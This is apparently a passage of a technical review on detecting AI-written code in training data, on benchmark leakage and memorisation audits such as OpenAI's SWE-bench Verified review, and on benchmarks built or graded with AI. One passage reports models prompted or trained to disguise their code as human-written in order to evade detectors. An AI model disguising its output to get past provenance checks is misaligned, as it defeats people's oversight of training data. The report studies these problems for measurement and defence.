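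Detectors can be less accurate on new tools and later versions of existing ones. One that had not been trained on Claude Code's commits found 0.5 per cent of them at the threshold set on other agents. Another, trained on data from June 2025 and never updated, had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a change in how often Copilot's standard phrases appeared in commit messages. GPT-6 Sol, a much stronger model, reached about 0.80 as the judge on a smaller sample, similar to the simple detectors.

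*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much higher F1 score, 97.2 per cent, but for a different task. Its classifier identified which of five known agents had opened a pull request. Every pull request came from one of the five, so the classifier did not have to decide whether an agent was involved.

A classifier can also learn differences between its human and AI-written training examples that are unrelated to who wrote them. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, all the human code was at least 15 years old, and 56 per cent of the AI-written samples concerned web and application development, compared with 26 per cent of the human ones. A classifier could score well on that data partly by recognising old code or web code. Using recent human examples avoids the age difference, but some of them may be AI-written. For *Droid*, Orel and colleagues tried to reduce such mislabelling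 by removing the 7 per cent of human samples that were hardest for an earlier classifier to classify, which improved the scores slightly.

### Mixed authorship and the four *Droid* classes

A two-way test assumes that a file is either human-written or AI-written. The *Droid* dataset has four classes:

- Human-written code, which people wrote entirely.
- AI-generated code, which a model wrote from a description or a task.
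- Machine-refined code, which a person started and a model extended, completed or rewrote.
- Adversarial code, which comes from models that the researchers had prompted or trained to imitate human style.

For some samples in the machine-refined class, Orel and colleagues kept the first 10 to 85 per cent of a person's lines and had a model write the rest. The class therefore includes both AI-written files, with as few as 10 human lines in 100, and AI-assisted files, with as many as 85. A two-way classifier has to label each file as human or AI, and the few lines from the smaller contributor may hardly affect the file's overall style.

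Adding the mixed class lowered the scores, even on familiar kinds of code. The F1 score of one large *Droid* classifier on research code fell from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with three. In *AICD Bench*, the best classifier recognised only 39 per cent of mixed files and labelled 58 per cent of them fully AI-generated. It also put 23 per cent of human-written files in one of the three classes that involve AI.

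Mixed files are hard to classify partly because it's unclear what counts as "AI-generated". Many of the misclassified ones came from SwallowCode, a collection of human-written programs that Llama 3.3 had rewritten. If the model produced most of the final text, "AI-generated" is a reasonable label, even though a person designed the program. A developer worried about repetitive style might want to exclude such a file, while one worried about wrong algorithms might want to keep it.

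Detectors can also miss adversarial code, which is AI-written code disguised as human-written. The commercial detector GPTZero found 10 per cent of it. Another detector, M4, found 73 per cent, but recognised only 40 per cent of human-written code as human. The *Droid* classifiers found 92 per cent after training on similar examples, so detectors can learn to recognise a disguise if their developers have samples of it. Ordinary editing matters more for most training corpora, because many developers edit AI-written code but few have any reason to disguise it.

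### Detectors based on token probabilities

Another group of detectors needs no labelled examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable a piece of code is, since models tend to write tokens to which other models also assign high probability. The score L(x) is the average log-probability of the tokens in code x, so it rises as perplexity falls.

Predictability alone is a weak clue, because people write plenty of predictable code. DetectGPT, a detector designed for ordinary text, therefore makes many slightly altered copies of the passage and measures how far the score drops:

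d(x) = L(x) − average L(altered copies)

The score of AI-written text usually drops more, because a model tends to choose wording near a peak of probability, where almost any change makes the text less likely. Suppose an AI-written function has an L of −0.4 and its altered copies average −0.7, a drop of 0.3. If a human-written function drops only 0.1, from −0.6 to −0.7, a threshold of 0.2 would separate the two. DetectCodeGPT adapts the method to code by altering stylistic details, such as spaces and line breaks, where people and models differ most.

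Choosing a detector's threshold is difficult without labelled code from the same kind of project. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran DetectCodeGPT with its default threshold on eight active projects. The share of code it flagged fell between 2021 and 2025, while AI use was rising quickly elsewhere. Copilot was still in preview in late 2021 and ChatGPT did not exist, so most of the early flags were probably false alarms. Ji and colleagues had no reliable labels for measuring the errors and describe their results as a proxy.

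Tests on labelled code are not encouraging either. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, had an average F1 score of 0.68 across the three kinds of code in *Droid*. On *AICD Bench* it scored 0.45, slightly below random guessing. The rules of a programming language make many tokens predictable whoever writes them, so human-written and AI-written code have fewer ways to differ. The scoring model may also rate popular human-written code as predictable because that code was in its training data. If so, a filter of this kind would be most likely to discard well-known code that many projects have copied.

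### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's output as the model generates it. In a method that Ji and colleagues describe, the software splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each token, based on the preceding tokens, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that uses the same rule can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

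If the lists are equal in size, about half the tokens in human-written code should be green. For G green tokens out of T, the test score is:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose the model picks a green token 75 per cent of the time when it has a free choice. In a passage of 200 tokens, all free choices, 150 would be green and the z score would be 7.1, which would almost never happen by chance. But in code, syntax and earlier variable names determine many tokens. If only 40 of the 200 were free choices, about 30 of those and 80 of the other 160 would be green. The z score would then be 1.4, and about 8 per cent of human-written passages would score at least as high.

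A stronger preference for green tokens would make the watermark easier to detect, but it would also push the model towards worse choices, and one wrong token can break a program. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that watermarks make ordinary text less coherent.

Incomplete coverage is the greater obstacle to using watermarks to filter a training corpus. The company that runs the model has to add the watermark and share a way to check it. If one company refuses, watermarks can't identify code from its models. Wang and colleagues rejected watermarks for their study because the method can't identify code that already exists and works poorly on fragments that people copy between sites. No one appears to have measured a detection rate for watermarked code in public repositories. If the main coding tools adopted watermarks, the method might help with long, newly written files, but short functions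 would remain difficult to identify.

### A filter on 1,000 files

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 files, 300 of them written by AI. A detector finds 80 per cent of the AI-written files and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the human-written ones. Deleting every flagged file removes 240 AI-written and 70 human-written files. Of the 690 that remain, 60 are AI-written, or 8.7 per cent. If the detector found only 50 per cent of the AI-written files and wrongly flagged the same 70 human-written ones, 150 of the remaining 780 files would be AI-written, or 19.2 per cent.

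In general, if AI wrote a share p of the files, and the detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share e of the rest, the AI-written share after filtering is:

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − e))

The table adds two cases based on measured rates. In the test by Horikawa and colleagues, a detector that used only the code changes found 39 per cent of agents' commits, and its precision implies it wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the human ones. In the mathematical proof project, accounts and trailers identified 28 per cent of the AI-written commits, and the calculation assumes no false alarms.

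| Filter | AI-written files removed | Human-written files removed | AI-written share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 10% false alarms | 240 | 70 | 8.7% |
| 50% detection, 10% false alarms | 150 | 70 | 19.2% |
| Detector using only the code | 116 | 100 | 23.5% |
| Accounts and trailers | 85 | 0 | 23.5% |

The last two filters leave the same share of AI-written files, but the detector also discards 100 human-written files. Both rates come from commits and may not apply to files, and the trailer rate comes from a single project. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should recover the available trailers before trying a detector.

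A filter removes more human-written files for each AI-written one when AI-written code is rarer. If AI wrote 90 of the 1,000 files, the detector that catches 80 per cent of AI-written files and wrongly flags 10 per cent of human-written ones would remove 72 AI-written files and 91 human-written ones. That share of AI-written files is close to the high estimate for a corpus from August 2025.

The human-written files that a filter removed by mistake would probably not be a random sample. Orel and colleagues examined human-written code that every detector in *AICD Bench* had misclassified as AI-written. They found no typical signs of AI in it and concluded that the detectors had flagged it because it differed from the human code in the detectors' training data. A filter with this fault would delete unusual human code, which a developer worried about model collapse most wants to keep.

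### Filtering by authorship or by quality

Many developers prefer to filter code by quality rather than by authorship. They can compile it, run its tests, scan it for security flaws or have a model rate it. Suppose that a dataset contains 300 AI-written files, 60 of them faulty, and 700 human-written files, 70 of them faulty. A perfect authorship filter would leave the 700 human-written files, 10 per cent of them faulty. A quality filter that caught only half of the faulty files and wrongly removed a tenth of the good ones would leave 848 files, 7.7 per cent of them faulty. The quality filter does better, even though AI-written files are twice as likely to be faulty in this example, because it also removes faulty human-written files.

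A quality filter also keeps useful machine-written code, whereas a strict authorship filter would remove SwallowCode, a dataset built to provide better training data.

Developers may want to filter by authorship because a quality filter can miss some problems with AI-written code. In the example, 29 per cent of the files that pass the quality filter are AI-written, almost the same share as before. If these files use the same few approaches or favour the same libraries, the corpus loses variety even if every file is correct. Tests also miss some faults, and in the retraining experiments models got worse even when most of their training programs had passed a compile check. Many repository files can't run on their own because they need a database, a paid service or the rest of a large project. Developers may also need to know who wrote the code for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as comparing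 models trained with and without AI-written files.

The two approaches work well together if developers use authorship to label files instead of deleting them, so that a wrong label doesn't remove a file from the collection. A developer could run quality checks on everything, keep code from before 2022 as a reserve of human work, and store any trailers or authorship records with the newer files. The developer could then give files from marked commits less weight in training or cap their share of the training data.

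## Audits of benchmark leakage through public code

Models have memorised some public benchmark answers, which can raise their scores without making them more skilled. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, where people wrote the reference fixes before coding agents were common. AI-written code can add copies of such answers, but nobody appears to have measured how many.

### Four routes into a training corpus

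Benchmark solutions leak most directly through the original fix in the project's own code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) studied six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85 per cent of their source repositories in The Stack v2. More than half of the fixes were still in place in those repositories.

Benchmarks can also leak through copied code. Developers fork whole projects and paste files from popular libraries into their own repositories. The Stack v3 leaves out most forks but not these pasted files, and deduplication still keeps one copy of each.

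People also discuss fixes in issue threads, release notes and tutorials. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of SWE-bench in which 32.67 per cent of successful patches involved a solution already given in the issue text or comments. A model can sometimes read such an answer in the task itself, so that figure doesn't measure memorisation. But the threads are public, so a crawler can collect them too.

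People publish AI-written solutions to benchmark tasks and transcripts of agents working on those tasks. An agent may also reproduce a known fix in a new project without anyone noticing. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists synthetic data and examples distilled from other models among the material that can still point to an answer after developers remove exact duplicates, but it doesn't give the share of each.

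Only this last route depends on AI-written code. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring it in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that teach the solution to a benchmark problem in different words. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76 per cent of a set of problems from the contest site CodeForces, but did not count how many of these items a model had written.

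Even a reliable count of AI-written copies would not show how much they add to leakage. If a corpus contains the original fix and three AI-written versions, deleting those versions still leaves the answer. AI-written copies matter most when the original is missing, for example because the developer excluded the benchmark's repositories. A useful audit would therefore count the tasks whose answers appear only in AI-written files, using commit records to identify which files AI wrote.

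### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks and rejected those with faulty tests or vague descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

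OpenAI first noticed the leakage when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, tests and reference fix. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the reply contained. OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away, and people reviewed the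 strongest examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 saw a task identifier and part of a sentence saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and gave the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password. The hint did not mention passwords.
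- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. However, the fix consisted of deleting those lines. They were in the project before the fix, and an agent working on the task can read them there. The example shows that the model had memorised Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix.
- Gemini 3 Flash saw only a task identifier. It gave details of the description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers.

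OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that memorisation occurred but not how common it was. OpenAI also says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but publishes no figures for this. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a follow-up in which human experts reveal each task description piece by piece and check whether the model adds details it has not yet been shown. This makes it easier to tell memory from a good guess based on a hint.

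OpenAI's other finding concerned the tests. It examined 138 tasks, or 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent, which is 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions |
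| Tests check for behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, but the description covers one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4 per cent fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were difficult for o3. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty, and a model that solved every sound task but no faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room for legitimate improvement.

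Benchmark leakage and overly specific tests make each other worse. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, while a model that is better at programming but hasn't memorised the fix may fail with a correct solution that uses a different name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has faults of its own. The same questioning produced fewer and milder signs of memorisation there, and no model recited a complete fix. Scores on SWE-bench Pro are also much lower, but leakage is not the only possible reason. For example, Singhal and colleagues report that one of their midtrained Nvidia models scored 64.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 35.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. The two benchmarks contain different tasks with different tests, so the 29-point gap reflects differences in difficulty and test quality as well as leakage.

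### Experiments with deliberate leakage

Researchers can measure the effect of leakage directly by adding test answers to the training data. Evertz and colleagues did this with CodeT5+, a small code model, and three datasets for detecting security flaws. They first fine-tuned the model on separate training examples, then trained further versions with 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the test set added.

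Leaking 20 per cent of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the amount leaked. This was heavy exposure, because the model trained on the leaked examples for ten passes just before the test, with the correct answers attached. In a crawl of public code, the same function might appear once, without a label showing whether it is secure.

Evertz and colleagues also looked for memorisation in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They took 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, one of the three datasets, and asked each model, given the first half of each, to complete the rest. No model produced an exact or close match. With no matches in 100 attempts, a model's true rate of recall is probably below 3 per cent.

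The models may still have trained on the code, since a model can learn from a file without being able to recite it. Evertz and colleagues found none of the PrimeVul repositories in the web crawls used for GPT-3, but model developers often collect code directly from GitHub. The result is also consistent with OpenAI's, because OpenAI tested newer models on a few very well-known projects and let its questioner keep changing its approach for 15 turns.

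The form of the leak matters as well. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, compared four cases:

- The training data contain only the question.
- They contain only the answer.
- They contain both, but in separate places.
- They contain the question and answer together.

For large models, the study used LLaMA and StarCoder, whose training data are public. It built test sets of 100 examples from code in that data, and made comparison sets by renaming variables and functions. Leakage raised scores significantly only when a description and its function had appeared together in the training data. In that case, scores for generating code were 5.6 to 21.8 per cent higher than on the renamed versions. The absolute gains were small. StarCoder's score for Java, for example, rose from 25.35 to 27.90 on one measure.

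These scores measure how closely the generated code resembles the reference, not whether it works, so they can't be converted into pass@1. The renamed code may also have been slightly harder because its names were less natural, which would exaggerate the effect of leakage.

Yang and colleagues could control the leak more precisely in small models that they trained from scratch. Paired leaks substantially raised GPT-2's scores when the researchers tested the model straight after pretraining. The advantage disappeared after they fine-tuned the model for 50 passes on as many as 100,000 examples. Later training can therefore hide or erase the effect, at least in a model with 150 million parameters.

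These findings suggest that how developers package repository code matters for leakage. A snapshot usually contains a fix without the issue that prompted it, while a corpus of pull requests often contains both. The edit_only example shows that the fix alone can still help a model if the tests depend on one unusual name, but pull-request data probably needs stricter filtering than snapshots.

### The effect on a benchmark score

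The inflation depends on how many tasks leaked and how much the leak helps. Let t be the model's solve rate on tasks it has not seen, q the share of tasks that leaked, and r its solve rate on those. If the leaked tasks are no easier than the rest:

score = (1 − q) × t + q × r

Take a model with a true solve rate of 60 per cent. If 20 per cent of the tasks leaked and it solves 95 per cent of those, its score is:

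(0.80 × 0.60) + (0.20 × 0.95) = 0.67

The leak adds seven points to this model's score, enough to rank it above a better model that solves 65 per cent without having seen any of the answers.

The inflation equals q × (r − t), so the same leak raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. In every row of the table, q is 20 per cent and r is 95 per cent. The last column shows how much of the reported score would disappear if the benchmark dropped the leaked tasks.

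| True solve rate | Reported score | Inflation | Share of the score lost without leaked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 15 points | 43% |
| 60% | 67% | 7 points | 10% |
| 75% | 79% | 4 points | 5% |
| 90% | 91% | 1 point | 1% |

A solve rate on leaked tasks (r) of 95 per cent may be too high for many models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on three copies of six complete mathematics and science benchmarks, mixed with other data. The model averaged 53.3 per cent on those benchmarks, against 42.5 per cent for a version trained only on clean data. It still got almost half of the leaked questions wrong. If r were 70 per cent in the first example, the leak would add only two points.

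### Detecting what a model has trained on

An auditor could correct a score by removing the leaked tasks, but most companies do not publish the training data that would show which tasks leaked. Researchers have therefore tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular piece of code. Detecting whether AI wrote the code is a separate problem.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, tested nine methods on eight code models with 1.1 to 33 billion parameters. They collected 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half came from public training corpora and half from code published after 2023, by which time the models' training data had been fixed.

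The simplest method uses perplexity, on the assumption that a model finds familiar code easier to predict. Its average AUC for Python was 0.612, where 0.5 is random guessing, and most of the other methods did no better. The best, ReCaLL, reached 0.796. It puts some code that the model has not seen in front of the function and measures how much this changes the function's average log-probability:

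s(x) = log p(x) − log p(x given the unseen code)

New code tends to become easier to predict after other new code, while memorised code gains less or becomes harder to predict.

ReCaLL is still too weak to identify individual leaked tasks reliably. It found 28 per cent of the functions from the training data at a setting that wrongly flags 5 per cent of unseen functions. At those rates, on a benchmark with 1,000 tasks, 200 of them leaked, it would flag about 56 of the leaked tasks, miss the other 144, and wrongly flag about 40 clean ones.

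Rewriting code makes detection harder. When Li and colleagues renamed identifiers and changed some statements in the training functions, ReCaLL's AUC for StarCoder2-7B fell from 0.830 to 0.699. The perplexity method did slightly worse than chance. AI-written versions of benchmark answers would probably also be harder to detect.

The tests may also overstate how well the detectors work, because the unseen code is newer than the training code. When Li and colleagues replaced the original unseen functions with ones from 2026, the perplexity method's AUC rose from 0.578 to 0.738 on the same models. The method was partly detecting unfamiliar libraries and names.

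Most of these methods need the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not provide. BenchChecker instead combines the model's answers with public records. It first tests whether the model trained on a repository. It picks snippets that appear several times in that repository, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context, then gives the model the start of each snippet and asks it to produce the rest.

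If a model that had never seen the repository would succeed with probability P₀, its chance of at least k successes in n attempts is:

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

With P₀ = 0.1, six or more successes in 20 attempts would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. This figure holds if the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true of snippets from one project.

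BenchChecker examines the last version of a task's original repository before the model's training cut-off. If the benchmark's fix is still there, or equivalent code passes the task's tests, it marks the task as leaked. On three open models, its AUC was around 0.9. Much of that accuracy comes from the project's history, so a flag means the model probably trained on the fix, but doesn't show that the model remembers it. BenchChecker also looks only for the original repository, so it would miss an AI-written copy elsewhere.

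Wu and colleagues used it to remove leaked tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several programming languages. On medium-difficulty tasks, the solve rates of the top ten entries fell by more than 20 per cent of their original values. However, the remaining tasks were not a random sample. They include those whose fixes developers later rewrote or removed, which may be harder for other reasons.

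The effect shrank from 40 per cent for models from 2023 to 5 per cent for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues attribute this to newer models' better general ability, and it could happen with no reduction in leakage. In the table of inflated scores, when the share of leaked tasks stays at a fifth, the loss falls from 43 to 5 per cent as the true solve rate rises from 20 to 75 per cent.

### Removing answers before training

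Developers can try to remove benchmark material from a corpus before they train on it, a process called decontamination. The main methods are to exclude whole repositories and to search for overlapping text.

For the midtraining recipe they published in October 2026, Singhal and colleagues removed the SWE-bench repositories and their forks from their repository data, along with any files containing solutions to HumanEval, MBPP or LiveCodeBench problems. They also removed every repository used in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and three other benchmarks from their collection of code changes.

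Excluding a repository from the training data works even if the fix has changed since the benchmark appeared, because it removes every file in the repository. It also removes good code. The loss is small for SWE-bench's 12 repositories but grows as benchmarks draw on more projects. Exclusion doesn't remove files that people have copied into other projects, or fixes that an agent has rewritten there.

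Agent transcripts need a separate check because an agent can find the official fix in the project's later history or on the internet and copy it, which leaves the task and its answer together in the transcript. Singhal and colleagues filtered out such cases. Their filters removed 8,935 transcripts from an early set, 6,960 because they were unfinished, 1,959 because they ended in repetitive loops, and 16 for all other reasons, including copied solutions. Either copying was rare in that set or the filters missed most of it.

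A text search looks for long passages that a training file shares with a benchmark. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 matching words, and for GPT-4 it looked for matching strings of 50 characters. These searches catch copied answers but not rewritten ones. For example, these two Python functions give the same result for every year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

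def check(y):
    if y % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return y % 4 == 0
```

Rewritten versions of a benchmark item may share no long run of words or characters with the original, so a search for long matches misses them. Language models and people can both produce many such versions. Filtering on much shorter matches would catch more of them but would also remove a great deal of ordinary code.

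Spiesberger and colleagues tested published decontamination methods on the rewritten solutions they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matches. All the methods together removed 10.9 per cent for CodeForces and 0.6 per cent for MBPP.

It is debatable whether a developer should remove all of these equivalent programs. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common task in ordinary programs. A model that has learnt to do this from other people's code has acquired a real skill. Removing every equivalent program to protect one benchmark would make the model worse at everyday work.

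The case for treating rewritten benchmark problems in training data as contamination rests on a fine-tuning experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the MBPP problems. The model's score rose by about two points on those problems and seven points on the other half, which it had not seen. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the model seems to have become better at MBPP's kind of question more than at programming in general. This suggests that a benchmark score can be misleading even when the model has memorised none of the answers.

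### Dated, private and refreshed benchmarks

Evertz and colleagues recommend testing a model on material from after its training cut-off. An original fix written after that date cannot have leaked into the training data. LiveCodeBench follows this principle by continually adding new contest problems.

If a model does much better on problems from before its training cut-off than on later ones, it may have memorised some answers. But the later problems may also be harder, or use libraries that the model does not know. Comparing models with different cut-offs would help, because a change in difficulty should affect all of them at the same date, while a drop caused by memorisation should appear at each model's own cut-off.

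Testing a model on tasks created after its training cutoff rules out copying, but not the similarity that Spiesberger and colleagues found, because a new task can resemble an old one. The protection is also temporary, since the next model's training data may include the new tasks. If coding agents wrote the new fixes, the test material is AI-written.

Some recent benchmark papers check for memorisation after the test. *DDBench* (2026), which tests debugging of systems that run on several computers, compared agents' 204 successful patches with the original fixes. 44 patches shared no line with the original. Of the other 160, 155 were examined further, and 38 of those made equivalent changes that were written differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that successful solutions to its tasks did not closely match the originals either. It adds that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench versions for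 signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores.

Such comparisons can reveal a recited answer, but they can't rule out memory, because a model may remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. A match also doesn't prove recitation, since two programmers working independently may write the same one-line correction.

Private benchmarks offer stronger protection because crawlers cannot reach them. OpenAI cites its GDPval benchmark as an example, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach is expensive, and outsiders cannot check the tasks for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers also weakens secrecy, because the evaluator has to send it the tasks and trust the company not to keep them for training.

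Publishers of public benchmarks can protect their files with passwords or canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that the publisher puts in every file so that model developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. It works only if developers search for it and every copy keeps it. An agent's solution to a benchmark problem in someone else's repository would not contain the string.

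Continually replacing the tasks probably protects public benchmarks from leakage best, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If a new model scores higher on this year's tasks than an old model did on last year's, the reason may be that the tasks became easier. Evaluators can solve this problem by running both models on the new tasks, if the old model is still available.

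## Benchmarks built or graded with AI-written material

Drawing benchmark tasks from recent commits reduces leakage, but agents write a growing share of those commits. A fresh benchmark may therefore partly test whether a model makes the same design choices as another model. AI can also write a task's description and tests, and grade the solutions. The size of the resulting errors is mostly unknown, and tasks taken from people's work have serious faults too. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and attributes this to the way people collaborate on software.

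### Fresh tasks from agents' commits

A task's tests often depend on arbitrary choices in the original code change, such as the wording of an error message. If an AI agent wrote that change, a model from the same family may match those choices more often than other models do, because it tends to write similar code.

Suppose models A and B each solve 60 per cent of tasks based on human-written changes. Agents from A's family wrote the changes behind another 22 per cent of the benchmark, which was the agents' share of public pull requests in July 2026. If A solves 70 per cent of those tasks and B solves 55 per cent, their scores are:

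A: (0.78 × 60) + (0.22 × 70) = 62.2

B: (0.78 × 60) + (0.22 × 55) = 58.9

Model A leads by 3.3 points even though it is no better at programming. The solve rates of 70 and 55 per cent are invented, and the real advantage could be close to zero. If agents from many companies had written the changes, the models' advantages would partly cancel out. But Claude Code opened most of the agent pull requests in Amplifying's June sample, so one model family's coding style could dominate a benchmark built from recent work.

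If benchmark builders excluded every project with agent commits, few established projects would remain. In the data that Horikawa and colleagues collected for June 2025 to August 2026, 906 of 1,226 repositories had commits signed by Claude Code, and 697 had commits from Copilot's agent. Selecting individual commits is more practical, since agents signed only a small share of all commits, but a person's fix may still be surrounded by functions that an agent wrote.

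Excluding agents' changes makes a benchmark less representative, because maintaining AI-written code is now part of ordinary programming. A benchmark could instead keep those tasks and report separate scores for changes labeled as an agent's and for the rest. Comparing the scores would show whether a company's models did unusually well on changes labeled as its own agent's work.

### Authorship filters in existing benchmarks

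Some benchmarks filter out AI-written material, though not always the code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tests models on code review, using pull requests from the six months before its freeze date. It excludes pull requests in which more than 30 per cent of the comments look AI-generated. Its software flags comments with stock phrases, comments with several headings or table rows, and very long comments with headings. These rules would catch a chatbot's formatted report but miss a one-sentence AI comment. They apply only to the reference answers, which are meant to be human reviewers' comments, so the code under review may still be AI-written.

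*CodeTaste* (2026) tests whether models can restructure code as well as people do. It takes candidate commits from 2023, 2024, 2025 and an older dataset, and filters them by keyword, size and type of change. A small language model then scores the commit messages and the code, which narrows 640 candidates to 100 tasks. The selection criteria do not include authorship. The scoring step could favour agents' commits, because Claude Code writes much longer commit messages than people do and the scoring model may give fuller explanations higher scores.

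To exclude agents' changes, a benchmark builder could adapt a rule from *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which counts a pull request as human only if it comes from an ordinary user account and its title, description and branch name contain no AI marker. The study describes the result as "strictly the arm without detected agent markers". Hand checks also help. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) describes removing 1,044 pull requests from a supposedly human set after inspection showed that automated agents had created some of them.

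### Errors in each part of a task

AI can supply any of four parts of a task, and the errors push scores in different directions.

| Part that AI supplies | Possible error | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Description | It omits something that the tests check | Too low |
| Description | It gives away details of the solution | Too high |
| Reference solution | It contains a fault that the tests then require | Too low for models that avoid the fault |
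| Tests | They skip cases that the writing model overlooked | Too high |
| Grader | It prefers a familiar style | Too high for related models |

People who write tests make the same kinds of error as AI models do, but AI-written tests pose an additional risk because the model under test may overlook the same cases as the model that wrote them. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's solutions are wrong. If independent tests miss a tenth of the wrong ones, 2 per cent of all solutions pass when they should fail. If the tests miss half because the model that wrote them tends to overlook the same cases, the figure is 10 per cent.

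An AI-written reference solution can distort a model's score even though most scoring programs never compare the model's answer with it. The tests must accept the reference solution, so they can build in its mistakes and arbitrary choices.

### PolyCodeEval

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,590 tasks built from 58 open-source projects in five programming languages. In 2,324 of the tasks, a model rewrites a function removed from a project, working from a description. In the rest, it writes a whole file or project. The original code is the reference solution. The rules for admitting projects cover licences, builds and tests but not authorship, so some of that code may be AI-written.

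Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions after reading the original code and related material, with instructions not to add behaviour that the material didn't support. Three models (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Sonnet itself) then scored each description for completeness, clarity, consistency with the code and whether a programmer could work from it. The researchers checked and revised any description with an overall score of 3.5 or less, and repeated the scoring until every description passed.

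Sonnet therefore helped to grade its own writing. If the overall score were a plain average on a five-point scale, a 5 from Sonnet and a 3 from each of the other two models would give 3.67, and the description would pass. Without Sonnet's score, the average would be 3 and the description would go to a person. A person might never see an omission that all three models missed.

All three models were also tested. Given only the prompt for each function, Sonnet solved 40.4 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.4 48.8 per cent and DeepSeek 50.7 per cent. Sonnet scored lowest even though it had written the descriptions, but writing them may still have raised its score. On whole projects, Claude Code with Sonnet beat Codex with GPT-5.4 by one project out of 58, both with and without an outline of the project's files.

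Yang, Jiang and colleagues had no human-written descriptions for comparison. A direct test would have people and each of the models describe the same tasks, and then run every model on every set. The home advantage of model A would be:

H = (A's score on A's descriptions − A's score on the others) − (other models' score on A's descriptions − their score on the others)

Subtracting the second bracket allows for the possibility that A writes clearer descriptions, which would help every model. If A's descriptions raised its own score by three points and the other models' scores by one, the home advantage would be two points.

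The results depend heavily on what a model is told. RepoCoder, a tool that finds relevant code elsewhere in the project and adds it to the prompt, raised GPT-5.4's solve rate from 48.8 to 71.7 per cent. Many of the original failures must have come from missing information about the project. A programmer would look up much of that information in the code, so leaving it out isn't necessarily a fault in the descriptions. But a score based on a description alone partly measures what the description's writer chose to include.

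Sonnet also wrote some of the tests. At first, only 27 of the 58 projects had tests that ran more than 85 per cent of their lines. Sonnet received the source code, the existing tests and a report on which lines they missed, and wrote more tests. Every project then passed 85 per cent and average coverage rose from 79.7 to 93.9 per cent, though a test can run a line without checking that its result is right.

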